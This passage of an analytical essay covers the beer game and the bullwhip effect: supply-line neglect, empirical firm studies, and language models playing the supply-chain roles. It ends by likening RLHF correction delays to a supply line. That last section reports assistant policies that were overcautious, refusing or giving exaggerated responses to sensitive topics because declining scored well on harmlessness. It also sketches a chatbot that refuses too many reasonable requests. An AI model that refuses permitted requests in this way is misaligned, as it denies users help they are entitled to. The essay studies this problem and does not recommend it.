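These extra cases are called phantom orders because they exceed what the buyer needs to meet demand. The player in this example counts every pending order and still orders more and more, so a high β does not prevent phantom orders when the target keeps rising.

Across all 240 players, the new rule fitted no better than the old one, and β was still far below 1. So the finding that most people underweight the supply line doesn't depend on assuming a fixed target. But the new rule did much better for 16 players whom the old rule had fitted badly. Among the 11 who weren't playing the factory, it raised the average R² from 0.24 to 0.56. When Dogan and Sterman held the expected delay at four weeks, the fit became significantly worse, which suggests that these players were reacting to late deliveries. Researchers should expect some improvement, though, when they pick the players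 whom one model fits worst and try several versions of a more flexible model.

The wholesaler who ordered 30,000 cases belongs to this group. Croson and colleagues report that a rule with rising targets raised the R² for that player and the team's distributor from below 0.05 to above 0.70.

Sterman and Dogan (2015), in *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here*, conclude that about 20 percent of players hoarded stock or placed phantom orders. Sterman, in *What the Beer Game can teach us about hoarding toilet paper*, adds that 22 percent placed orders of more than 25 times customer demand, or over 100 cases in a week. Such ordering can be rational in a real shortage, but the players were not competing with anyone for beer.

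Sterman and Dogan speculate that the urge to hoard evolved when food was scarce, and that stress can trigger it in situations where it makes no sense. Whether hoarding is strategic or emotional matters for policy. After Superstorm Sandy in 2012, a driver in New Jersey waited in a half-mile queue to buy gas with a tank three-quarters full. Sterman argues that purchase limits should shorten such queues if drivers are acting strategically, but could lengthen them if drivers are frightened, because a limit confirms that there is a shortage.

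### How players react to a backlog

Hoarders are a minority, and newer work suggests that most people order less aggressively in backlog than when they have stock, contrary to common belief. *Do Managers Overreact When in Backlog?* found this pattern in its players, who also became insensitive to how large the backlog was. The paper calls this insensitivity scope neglect and attributes it to emotional reactions that crowd out calculation.

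This counts against the comparison with drivers, which implies that people react more strongly when they are short. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, since Croson and colleagues compared groups that started with and without a buffer, while the newer paper compares behaviour in and out of backlog. But the newer result makes the lower α among players with extra stock harder to explain. It also means that a rule with the same α in all situations doesn't fit many players, and some of that error could affect the estimate of β.

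In an earlier analysis, *Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply Chains*, Oliva and Goncalves (2005) found a similar pattern but judged it less harshly. They report that the typical player ignored the supply line of pending orders, but limited the size of corrections and aimed for more stock than needed. This strategy is more stable than reacting in proportion to the shortage. Given what players could see, it also kept their own costs low, at the expense of suppliers further up the chain.

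Separating the two is difficult because a teammate's mistake can make a large order rational. A wholesaler who suddenly has to supply 200 cases needs to order a lot of beer, even if the retailer had no good reason to ask for it. *Unraveling Behavioral Ordering* (2022) separates such justified increases from irrational ordering by fitting three ordering models to data from a laboratory experiment, then simulates the cost of the irrational ordering. A wholesaler, distributor or factory that orders irrationally raises its own costs, but when a retailer does so, the relative costs are higher elsewhere in the chain in all three models. Retailers may therefore have the least reason to notice their own mistakes, even though everyone else has to react to their orders.

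## The bullwhip effect in real supply chains

Logistics executives at Procter & Gamble once examined orders for Pampers diapers. Babies use diapers at a steady rate, and shop sales varied only moderately. Distributors' orders varied much more, and Procter & Gamble's orders to suppliers such as 3M varied more still. The company named this increase in variation the bullwhip effect, as Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) recount in *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*.

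The story includes no figures and doesn't show why the distributors ordered as they did. Sterman's players amplified demand because they misjudged the delay. Lee and colleagues argue instead that sensible managers amplify demand because of how their supply chain works. If they are right, a company should change its prices, deliveries and information before retraining its managers.

Their technical paper of the same year, *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, starts with a shop that causes no bullwhip effect. Its manager has no reason to revise the demand forecast, the supplier always delivers after a fixed lead time, placing an order costs nothing, and the price never changes. The best plan is then an order-up-to rule with a constant target. Every order equals the previous period's demand, so the bullwhip ratio is 1. Lee and colleagues drop these conditions one at a time and find that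 a manager who minimizes costs then places orders that vary more than demand. The manager accounts for every pending order in all four cases.

### Forecasting from recent demand

Suppose a shop usually sells 20 units a week, and its manager estimates average sales from the last ten weeks. Deliveries take four weeks, so the manager keeps stock and supply line together at four weeks' expected sales, or 80 units. One week customers buy 30. The estimate rises to 21 and the target to 84, so the manager orders 34 units, 30 to replace what customers bought and 4 to reach the new target. Orders return to 20 for nine weeks. Then the busy week drops out of the average, the target falls back to 80, and the manager orders 16.

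Customers bought 10 extra units once, and the supplier saw a jump in orders of 14 followed by a dip of 4. The manager counted every pending order (β = 1).

Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, work out the general case. If the manager averages the last p periods, each order equals (1 + L/p) times the latest demand minus L/p times the demand p periods earlier. When demand in one period is uncorrelated with demand in another, the variances of the two parts add up, which gives

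$$\text{bullwhip ratio} \ge 1 + \frac{2L}{p} + \frac{2L^2}{p^2}$$

The two sides are equal if the manager holds no safety stock. A manager who also adjusts a safety stock to recent forecast errors amplifies demand further.

Chen and colleagues define L as the delivery time plus one, because an order placed at the end of period t arrives at the start of period t + L. L is therefore 1 for overnight delivery and 4 for the shop that was 12 units short.

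| Periods averaged (p) | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.48 | 2.12 | 3.88 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.48 | 2.12 |
| 20 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.48 |

The steadiness of orders depends only on the ratio of the lead time (L) to the length of the demand history averaged (p), so a manager whose lead time doubles needs to average twice as much history to keep orders equally steady. But a longer average takes longer to reflect a real change in demand.

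One could object that this manager did make a mistake. Average demand never changed, so the busy week carried no information and the target should have stayed at 80. Lee and colleagues' own model avoids the objection, because in it a busy week really does predict another. If half of any deviation from average demand carries over to the next week, the cheapest plan is to raise the target after a busy week. By their formula, the ratio is then 1.75 with overnight delivery and 2.8 with L = 4. (Both models let managers return surplus goods free of charge. Chen and colleagues report that this made little difference in simulations.)

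Lee and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning could explain some of the swings in the beer game, though they agree from their own experience that players also ignore orders already in the pipeline. The games with constant, publicly known demand later showed that amplification persists even when players don't need to forecast, but real managers nearly always have to forecast.

The problem compounds when each company treats its customer's orders as demand. Simchi-Levi gives formulas for longer chains in *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*. In a four-stage chain with L = 4 and p = 10 at each stage, the last stage's orders have at least 20 times the variance of customer demand. This lower bound falls to about 9 times if the retailer shares its demand forecast with every stage. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, the journal article on this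 model, likewise concludes that sharing demand information reduces the effect but can't eliminate it.

### Batches, promotions and shortages

Companies order in batches because each order costs money to process and ship. Procter & Gamble estimated that processing each customer invoice cost $35 to $75, and a full truck costs much less per case than a half-empty one. Suppose ten shops each sell an average of 20 units a day, with a standard deviation of 5, and each orders once every five working days. If they all order on Monday, the supplier receives orders for about 1,000 units that day and none for the rest of the week. By Lee and colleagues' formulas, the variance of daily orders is then 641 times the variance of the shops' combined daily sales. If each shop picks its day at random, the variance of orders is 65 times that of sales, and if two shops order each day, the two variances are equal.

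Orders in real supply chains tend to bunch together. Many factories run their planning software once a month, and some manufacturers receive more than 70 percent of a month's orders in the last week. Procter & Gamble responded by giving customers regular delivery appointments spread over the week and offering discounts to distributors who filled a truck with a mix of products.

Price promotions cause a similar pattern. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a retailer restocks to 100 units when the price is low and to only 30 when it is high. If customers buy a constant 20 units a week and the discount returns every nine weeks, the retailer orders nothing for three weeks, then 10, then 20 a week for four weeks, and then 90 when the price drops again. Buying ahead makes sense whenever the discount exceeds the cost of storage, and Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that 80 percent of transactions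 between grocery manufacturers and distributors were advance purchases of this kind. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by keeping its price low all the time, as Procter & Gamble tried to do in the early 1990s.

Shortages give buyers a reason to exaggerate their orders. Suppose a factory has 100 units and two shops need 100 each. If the factory divides its output in proportion to orders, and both shops order what they need, each gets 50. A shop that orders 200 while the other orders 100 gets about 67. If both order 200, each gets 50 again, and the factory has orders for 400 units when real demand is 200. Hewlett-Packard had this problem when it rationed its LaserJet III printer. Its managers couldn't tell real orders from inflated ones, and many resellers cancelled orders once the rationing ended. Excess inventory and unnecessary capacity cost the company millions of dollars.

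A supplier can remove most of the incentive to inflate orders by allocating scarce goods according to past sales, as General Motors did with its dealers. This rule doesn't end a real shortage, but buyers can no longer get a larger share by ordering more than they need.

### How common amplification is

These cases show that the four causes exist, but they provide little evidence of how often a typical company amplifies demand, because researchers writing about the bullwhip effect tend to pick companies where it occurs.

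*In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) compared the variance of goods flowing into entire US industries with the variance of those industries' sales. Wholesale industries amplified the variance, but retail industries generally didn't, and neither did most manufacturing industries. Although manufacturers are further from the customer, the demand they faced wasn't substantially more volatile than the demand retailers faced.

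That last finding matters because "bullwhip effect" can refer to two things. Udenio and Fransoo (2019), in *Bullwhip Effect*, distinguish the distortion at a single firm, whose orders vary more than its demand, from the growth of that distortion further up the chain. A firm can distort demand even if the swings don't keep growing up the chain.

Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, studied more than 4,000 public US companies between 1974 and 2008. At about 65 percent of them, orders varied more than demand. On average, the variance of a company's orders was 15.8 percent higher than the variance of its demand, though the median was only 6.7 percent higher. This amplification varied widely across companies, with a standard deviation nearly three times the mean.

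| Variance of orders minus variance of demand, as % of demand variance | All firms | Retail | Wholesale | Manufacturing | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 15.8 | −3.2 | 17.8 | 19.6 | 10.0 |
| Regular seasonal changes | −5.0 | −12.5 | −3.6 | −3.9 | −1.8 |
| Changes known less than a quarter ahead | 10.0 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.4 | 6.6 |
| Changes known one to three quarters ahead | 3.8 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
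| Changes known more than three quarters ahead | 5.8 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 3.3 |

(The parts don't add up exactly to the totals because of how Bray and Mendelson treated outliers.)

Firms amplified even the changes in demand that Bray and Mendelson could forecast nine months ahead, so last-minute panic can't fully explain the bullwhip effect. Ignoring pending orders could produce this pattern, because the resulting overshoot can be predicted from a firm's stock and earlier orders. A promotion calendar or a long production plan could also produce it.

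A later study, *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect Using Two-Echelon Data*, linked 5,494 US buyers and suppliers through the rules that make companies disclose their major customers. It found an average ratio of 1.90 between the two levels, much higher than Bray and Mendelson's figure. But the study compares two companies instead of one company's inflow and outflow, and it includes only customers big enough that suppliers have to name them.

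### Why seasons and time units change the answer

A company that expects a busy December can make goods in the summer and store them. Economists call this production smoothing, and it works against the bullwhip effect. It saves money when overtime and idle machines cost more than storage. In Bray and Mendelson's model, a firm amplifies demand only when mismatched inventory costs enough relative to uneven production.

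Suppose a toymaker sells 100 units a month for ten months and 400 a month in November and December, and plans to make 150 every month to prepare for the season. Demand also has random surprises with a variance of 100, and the toymaker's reactions to them triple that variance in production. With the seasons included, its bullwhip ratio is about 0.02, because production doesn't follow the large seasonal swing in sales. With the seasons removed, the ratio is 3. The ratio without the seasons is better for judging how the managers react to surprises, while the ratio with them better describes the total variation that suppliers must handle.

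Removing seasonality also changes the results for real industries. In Cachon and colleagues' data, as Bray and Mendelson summarize them, 39 of 75 industries amplified demand variability with seasonality included, and 61 did with it removed. Sterman found that the growth rate of US materials production has a standard deviation of 17.6 percent a year, compared with 11.7 percent for consumer goods. He used seasonally adjusted data, which helps explain why his finding seems to contradict Cachon and colleagues' results.

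Seasonal variation matters more when companies' data are combined. One firm's unexpected surge often coincides with another's slump, so these surprises partly cancel. Seasonal swings cancel less because firms often share them, as most toymakers do. When Bray and Mendelson grouped their firms into increasingly broad industries, average amplification fell from 15.8 percent to 5.5, then to 1.2, and finally below zero. An industry can therefore show no amplification even though most of its firms amplify.

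The ratio also depends on the time unit, as Croson and colleagues note, citing Chen and Lee. The ten shops that all order on Monday have a ratio of 641 in daily data and 1 in weekly data, because each week's order equals the previous five days' sales. The forecasting manager's orders swing more slowly, so the swings still show in data totaled over longer periods. With L = 4 and a ten-week average, the ratio is 2.12 for weekly figures, 1.86 for quarterly totals and 1.22 for yearly totals. Over a long enough period, every company orders about as much as it sells, and the ratio approaches 1.

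The right unit depends on the purpose. A supplier that can store a week's output is barely affected by the Monday peak, but a bakery has to staff for it.

### Neglect or deliberate stockpiling

After the recession that began in 2007, the construction machinery maker Caterpillar said its orders to suppliers would probably double if its sales rose by 15 percent in 2010, according to Supply Chain Digest.

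A beer-game player in a panic could have made this plan, but so could a manager who knew exactly what was on order. Caterpillar had let its stocks of parts run very low during the worst of the recession. Suppose it used 100 units of parts in the bad year, buying 65 and taking the other 35 from stock. If it then needed 115 and doubled its purchases to 130, it would have only 15 left over to rebuild its stock, less than half of the 35 it had used up.

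To tell the two apart, a researcher would need the company's records of what it had on order each week, when suppliers promised delivery, and what it cancelled. Bray and Mendelson used company accounts, which contain none of this. They estimated orders by adding the change in inventory to the cost of goods sold, so an order that never arrived doesn't appear. The phantom orders that resellers placed with Hewlett-Packard, for example, would not show up in the resellers' accounts.

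Even with an order book, fitting the ordering rule isn't enough to show that a buyer is neglecting outstanding orders. A buyer that expects to receive only half of what it has ordered should count only half of it, so the estimated β would be about 0.5 even though the buyer had forgotten nothing. Promised delivery dates and the supplier's past record would help to distinguish the buyer's doubts from neglect.

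Cancellations are better evidence of why a buyer ordered too much. A buyer who inflates orders on purpose knows that they are too large and should cancel as soon as supplies improve, while one who has lost track of them will tend to notice only when the goods pile up. Hewlett-Packard's resellers cancelled when the rationing ended, which suggests that they knew what they had ordered. The phone distributors who over-ordered from Motorola in late 1994 ended up with far too much stock. Lee and colleagues describe their orders as a defence against shortages like those of the previous two Christmas seasons. That is plausible, but the glut would look the same if some distributors had also failed to count the phones they already had on order.

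A change in the allocation rule would be an even better test. If a supplier starts to ration by past sales, strategic buyers no longer gain from exaggerating their orders, so their extra orders should disappear. Buyers who neglect their supply line would keep over-ordering, because they would still overlook what is already on the way.

Stockpiling before a tariff is easier to recognize because the tariff has a start date. An importer trying to avoid the tariff would place large orders only while the goods can still arrive before that date, and then buy less until the extra stock is gone. Large orders that can only arrive later need another explanation. The importer may be neglecting goods it has already ordered, expecting the tariff to rise again, or responding to growth in its own sales.

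### How much underweighting explains

Underweighting isn't needed to explain the size of the measured effect. The variances that Bray and Mendelson report give the average company a ratio of roughly 1.3 after seasonal changes are removed from both orders and demand. Even without batching, promotions or shortages, a manager with L = 2 who averages ten weeks of demand and counts every pending order would produce a ratio of 1.37 in quarterly data.

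This comparison doesn't show that real managers account for their supply lines, because some companies smooth production heavily, which could hide a good deal of over-ordering. The logistics professionals in Croson and Donohue's game underweighted their supply lines, though they may do better at work with proper records.

The decline in the effect over time is ambiguous for the same reason. Bray and Mendelson found that average amplification was a third lower in 1995–2008 than in 1974–1994. Better information technology could have shortened delays and made small orders cheaper, which would support Lee and colleagues. It could also have made pending orders easier for managers to see, which would support the underweighting explanation. *In search of intra-industry bullwhips* (Jin, DeHoratius and Schmidt, 2017) separates shipping, manufacturing and ordering to locate amplification more precisely.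 But even a firm that amplifies mainly through its ordering could do so for any of the reasons above.

The effect also can't be divided neatly among its causes. A promotion may start a swing that would soon have died out if the managers had counted their supply lines. Without the promotion there would have been no swing, and without the neglect of the supply lines it would have been small, so most of it could be attributed to either cause.

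No one can therefore say how much of the real bullwhip effect comes from underweighting, and the average figures are consistent with a share of zero. Underweighting is more likely to matter in markets such as commercial construction, where the pending orders belong to many firms. Even there, showing that it matters would require data on individual orders, which company accounts don't contain.

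## Language models as players

Researchers can have language models play the four roles in the beer game, rerun the same game many times with the same customer demand, and record every order. A team of people can play its first game only once, and company accounts rarely show why a buyer ordered too much.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave each role to a separate copy of a language model. Every week, each copy received a short description of its own stock, backlog and incoming order, and replied with the number of cases to order. They compared the results with games that more than 100 Georgia Tech students had played in teams under the same conditions. The best configuration's costs were 80 percent lower than the average student team's.

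| Average cost of a 20-week game | No help | Customer demand shared | Budget limit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | $11,743 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | $4,383 | $4,351 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,765 | $1,608 | $1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | $1,559 | $1,235 | $1,063 |
| Qwen | $728 | $678 | $708 | $652 |
| Student teams | $3,207 | – | – | – |

The choice of model mattered most. Supply-chain costs were 70 percent lower with GPT-5 mini than with GPT-4o mini, and 82 percent lower with Llama 4 Maverick than with Llama 3.3. Long and colleagues credit reasoning, meaning that newer models can work through a problem in steps before answering. That may be right, but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, broke the ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. It's also unclear which model performed best, because the paper's text names Qwen-3 4B while its cost table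 lists the same results under Qwen2.5 3B, an older model without built-in reasoning.

The 80 percent figure owes a lot to a few bad student teams. Costs for the 11 teams ranged from $695.50 to $8,784.50, with a median of $1,735. The best configuration was 62 percent below that median and only 6 percent below the best team. GPT-5 mini without help beat the students' average by a third, yet seven of the 11 teams spent less than it did. (Long and colleagues had already dropped a twelfth team that spent $208,920, so they could have reported a much larger gap.)

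A team that passed each incoming order up the chain unchanged would have had much lower costs than Sterman's average team, so low costs also don't show that the models counted their pending orders.

### Budget limits and shared data

Long and colleagues tried capping each player's total spending at twice total customer demand. This cut costs by 25 percent for GPT-5 mini, 39 percent for GPT-4o mini and 41 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3 percent for Qwen, which rarely needed it.

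A cap works whatever the player's β is, because even a player who ignores every pending order eventually runs out of money. But someone has to choose the cap, and Long and colleagues knew in advance what customers would buy. If a manager who expects to sell 100 cases sets the limit at 200 and customers then want 300, the cap causes a shortage.

The researchers also added an "orchestrator", a program that passes information to the players but makes no decisions. Sharing current customer demand lowered costs for every model, by between 7 and 38 percent. Sharing a five-week demand history with an analysis of its volatility lowered GPT-4o mini's costs by 69 percent, but the newer models did worse with it than with current demand alone.

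Information about pending orders helped the students in Haines and Hodges's experiment, but it helped the models little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. Long and colleagues don't report costs for this condition, so it's hard to say how much harm the information did.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44 percent when the prompt asked it to minimize a weighted average of backlog and holding costs instead of total costs. In Long and colleagues' table, the same change raises Qwen's cost from $728 to $1,236, although they call the effect on newer models negligible. The budget limit and shared demand changed Qwen's cost far less, so it is risky to treat a model's score as a fixed measure of its ability.

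### Agent bullwhip

In 30 runs of a 25-week game with identical customers, GPT-5 mini's average cost was $3,927, but its worst run cost $8,644. To describe this kind of unreliability, Long and colleagues look at how much the same player's order for the same week varies from run to run. If $q_{k,t}^{(r)}$ is the order that stage k places in week t of run r, the variance across runs is

$$\sigma_{k,t}^2 = \operatorname{Var}_r\left(q_{k,t}^{(r)}\right)$$

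Agent bullwhip is the growth of this variance from stage to stage up the chain, or from week to week at the same stage, when customer demand is the same in every run.

The ordinary bullwhip ratio is based on how orders vary across the weeks of one game. A factory that alternated between ordering 0 and 50 cases, the same way in every run, would have a very large bullwhip ratio but no agent bullwhip. In Qwen's games, the retailer's orders for week 15 hardly differed between runs, while the distributor's and the factory's differed widely. The spread persisted when customers bought 4 cases every week, as they did in Croson and colleagues' experiment.

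Agent bullwhip doesn't require anyone to neglect the supply line. Long and colleagues show this, perhaps without meaning to, in a mathematical model where every stage uses an order-up-to rule and counts all its pending orders. The only flaw is that each stage's target wobbles at random. A manager who aims 4 cases too high one week orders 4 extra, then 4 fewer the next week when the target returns to normal. The supplier treats both changes as changes in demand, revises its forecast, and adds a wobble of its own. Each stage multiplies the variance it receives by at least

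$$\Gamma = 1 + 2\theta\lambda + \frac{2\theta^2\lambda^2}{2-\lambda}$$

where λ is the weight of the newest order in the forecast and θ is the number of weeks of demand that the target covers. With θ = 4 and λ = 0.2, Γ is about 3.3. If all four stages wobble equally, the factory's orders then have at least 52 times the run-to-run variance of the retailer's, even though β is 1 throughout.

### Repeated sampling and training

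A language model's output is partly random, so it may give different answers to the same question. A common remedy is to ask many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 samples per order, but the orders still differed widely between runs.

They conclude that the models' ordering policy is at fault because it overreacts to backlogs or neglects pending orders. But a consistent mistake would produce the same poor result in every game. GPT-4o mini came fairly close to that, with high costs whose standard deviation was only 13 percent of the mean.

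Long and colleagues' other explanation is more convincing. Voting leaves some randomness, and the supply chain amplifies it. If a model is about equally likely to answer 8 or 12, a vote among 100 answers can go either way, so two games can get different orders that week and have different stocks and backlogs from then on. A low β could only make an existing difference grow.

Long and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that choices with better results become more likely. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization, which simulates a group of complete games and compares the costs that follow each order with those that follow the same role's order in the same week of the other games. During training, one model played all four roles and demand was generated randomly. They then tested the model on the usual jump in demand from 4 cases to 8.

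| Qwen-3 4B, 30 runs of 25 weeks | Average cost | Standard deviation as share of average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Untrained, with budget limit | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
| Trained | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

Training cut the average cost by 40 percent and halved the relative variation. The budget limit without training reduced the variation just as much but saved less money.

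In the version that worked best, which is the one in the table, Long and colleagues trained one model to play every role and rewarded each role for lowering its own costs from that week to the end of the game. They present the result as learning from the costs of the whole chain, but rewards based on those costs worked less well. When they trained four separate models, each on its own costs, the chain performed worse than it had with no training. The shared model may have learned how one role's orders affect the others. It also had four times as many decisions to learn from in each game as each separate model did, and the comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

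### Models as substitutes for people

Some researchers want language models to make the same mistakes as people, because simulated players are much cheaper than laboratory subjects. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, repeated Croson and Donohue's two treatments, with and without shared stock information, using 11 models without built-in reasoning. On their main test, only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini ordered significantly more steadily when stock information was shared.

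This isn't necessarily a failure to imitate people, because Zhang and colleagues required a p-value below 0.01. Neither the original human experiment nor the replications in Dallas and Wisconsin met that standard.

The results for individual roles are better evidence of a difference between GPT-4 and people. In the 2006 experiment, shared information mainly helped distributors and factories. With GPT-4, it helped the retailer and wholesaler but not the distributor or factory. The models also had an advantage over the human players because the shared figures included goods on order, which the original chart left out.

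Zhang and colleagues then compared the full distribution of orders using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of numbers would have to shift to match another. For Llama 3.3 70B, more than 70 percent of the distance in the beer game came from a difference in spread, not in the average.

In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the same two treatments with newer models, with 32 games of 20 weeks per condition. Orders became more variable up the chain in every kind of team, and shared information made orders steadier for all four models.

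| Variance of players' orders | Median, own stock only | Median, everyone's stock | Mean, own stock only | Mean, everyone's stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 | 39 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 29 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 | 58 | 40 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 31 | 14 |
| People, UT Dallas | 20.5 | 17.6 | 8,434 | 4,347 |
| People, Wisconsin-Madison | 30.9 | 19.8 | 1,148 | 4,647 |

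The medians are fairly close, although the human games lasted 48 weeks. The means are far apart because a few people placed enormous orders and the models didn't. Anyone who used these models to predict the costs of a human supply chain would therefore miss the players who raise those costs the most.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, also found amplification in all five models they tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the most, although it had done best on a one-period ordering task, where there are no pending orders to count. Sharing information reduced the amplification, but GPT-4o then tended to copy its partners. (Zhao and colleagues use β for the ratio of order variability between stages, which has nothing to do with the supply-line weight.)

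### Whether the models count pending orders

None of these studies reports a supply-line weight (β) for a language model. Jiang and colleagues come closest, with a regression like Croson and Donohue's. They found that the models gave pending orders less weight than stock in all 24 combinations of team and information (p < 0.001 each time). The same test found no underweighting in a simple ordering program that subtracts incoming shipments (p = 0.99), which supports the method. But they publish only the p-values, which indicate that β was typically below 1 but not how far below. A β of 0.9 could produce them as well as a β of 0.1.

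Their results show that a team can have lower costs and still underweight the supply line. Without shared information, DeepSeek-R1 teams spent $487 on average and DeepSeek-V3 teams $751, yet both underweighted it. So did two sets of players trained by reinforcement learning to maximize their own profits. Long and colleagues' trained model may have learned to count orders that had not yet arrived, or just to make smaller corrections. They did not fit an ordering rule that could distinguish these possibilities.

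Some of the neglect may come from the prompt. Long and colleagues' sample prompt lists the current stock and backlog, the last order and the last delivery, but makes the pipeline optional. A model that receives only those figures, with no record of earlier weeks, can't account for orders it placed three weeks ago.

The models are also old as of December 2026. OpenAI released the newest ones in these four-role games, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, in August 2025. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen-3 4B date from April 2025, GPT-4o mini from July 2024, and GPT-3.5 from 2022. Several were small, cheap models even when new, so the results are weak evidence of how the best current models would play.

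*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested more recent models in July 2026, but on a different task. A single model manages an importer's stock for 26 weeks, through port congestion, supplier failures and other disruptions, and can see all its orders in transit. A score of 0 matches a textbook order-up-to rule that counts every pending order and ignores news of disruptions. A score of 1 matches a program that works out the probability of each disruption and plans accordingly. GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.49. Grok 4.5 (−0.13) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (−0.23) did worse than the textbook rule, although all four models noticed at least 84 percent of the disruptions.

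The two games that Deb and Krishnan describe in detail contain opposite errors. DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by ordering 80 units when 117 were already in transit and customers were buying about 20 a week. Claude Sonnet 5 had an empty warehouse but ordered nothing because 104 units were on the way. Those units were stuck behind a congested port, as its own output showed. It gave the supply line full weight but misjudged when the goods would arrive.

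A model, like a buyer with an unreliable supplier, can also have good reason to discount pending orders. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a case in which a standard algorithm recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units as still on the way. An agent based on Google's Gemini worked out that several shipments were lost, counted only 390 units, and ordered 210.

A language model's β should be easier to measure than a person's, because each new session starts with no record of earlier questions. A researcher could present the same week several times and change one number at a time. If 10 more cases in stock reduce the order by 5, and 10 more cases on the way reduce it by 1, then α is 0.5 and β is 0.2.

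## Retraining a reward model through a delay

People who train language models also face a delay. Suppose users complain that a chatbot refuses too many reasonable requests. Any correction its developers make takes a retraining round to show. Complaints keep coming in the meantime, and the developers may respond with more changes.

Here the stock is how often the policy shows an unwanted behaviour. An order is any correction the developers decide on, such as a new labelling instruction, a few thousand extra comparisons or a penalty in the reward. It stays in the supply line until its effect shows in the policy's measured behaviour.

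Suppose developers want a chatbot to refuse 40 of every 100 borderline requests, but it refuses 52. Each week they order a correction for half of the excess they still see, although a correction takes four weeks to show. They order 24 points of correction before the first one takes effect. By week 9 the chatbot refuses only 25 of every 100 requests and answers many that it should refuse.

The example only works for a behaviour that a model can show too much or too little. A team that counted only wrongly refused requests would see the number fall every week and might mistake the overshoot for success.

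In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic report that many of their earlier policies were too cautious. These policies gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. They blame too much training for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A model can score well on harmful requests by declining to answer, which is easy to learn. Their labellers had also picked the more harmful of two responses, so the data showed what to avoid but not what a good answer looked like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

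In this account, the policies went too far because one goal was easier to learn than the other, not because anyone forgot a pending correction. An overcorrected model therefore isn't by itself evidence of a low β.

### From instruction to release

A new labelling instruction goes through several stages before it changes a released model. Labellers learn the instruction and then compare pairs of responses. The developers then retrain the reward model and the policy, evaluate several candidate versions, and release one. At each stage, they can check some aspect of the corrections that haven't reached users yet.

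| Stage | What the team can already check |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Whether labellers apply the new rule correctly to a few test cases |
| Labels | How often the preferred response shows the fault |
| Reward model | Which of two responses scores higher when only one has the fault |
| Policy | How often a candidate version shows the fault on a fixed set of requests |
| Limited release | How a small share of users reacts |

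Some corrections skip the early stages. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the chat models behind user-made AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For urgent safety and style problems, Meta used a short training step that learns directly from comparisons, without a reward model. A patch like this can take effect well before a new labelling instruction that targets the same fault. If the team forgets about the instruction, its correction later reaches a model that no longer needs it.

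### Weekly, monthly and five-hourly schedules

Production teams rarely go through these stages just once. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they keep updating their preference data, evaluation prompts, safety policies and reward models.

The early published schedules were roughly weekly. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models and policies about once a week, each time training new models on the old and new comparisons together. Meta's *Llama 2* paper (2023) reports that labels arrived in weekly batches and that the team trained five successive versions of the chat model. Before each new round, the team collected comparisons of responses from the latest version, because a reward model quickly becomes less accurate when the policy's responses change.

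Meta's character models came out more slowly. Nie and colleagues produced 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, or about one a month. Four of their labelling batches in late 2024 were 25 to 41 days apart, and each test on users lasted seven days.

Composer, the coding model in the programming tool Cursor, is at the other extreme. Its reward comes from users' reactions instead of paid labellers, and a new version can go out every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues' *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Users usually react within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues want the training data to come from the current version, or nearly so. They argue that older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

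That argument describes an automatic form of supply-line underweighting, in which an update based on an old version's mistakes may correct something that a later update has already fixed. Jackson and colleagues give this as a reason for their schedule but don't report a test of it. Nie and colleagues did test fresher data. When they trained on prompts from the latest version's conversations instead of earlier versions', one of their two measures of user engagement rose by 10.6 percent and the other by 1.6 percent. But they varied the prompts, not the delay of a correction, so the gain may be unrelated to overshoot.

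Lead times can be long even when new versions come out often. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a typical labelling contract that delivers data in weekly batches for six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and buyers hope to get most of their improvement from the later ones. A team on this contract could release a version every week and still wait a month or more for a new instruction to show its full effect.

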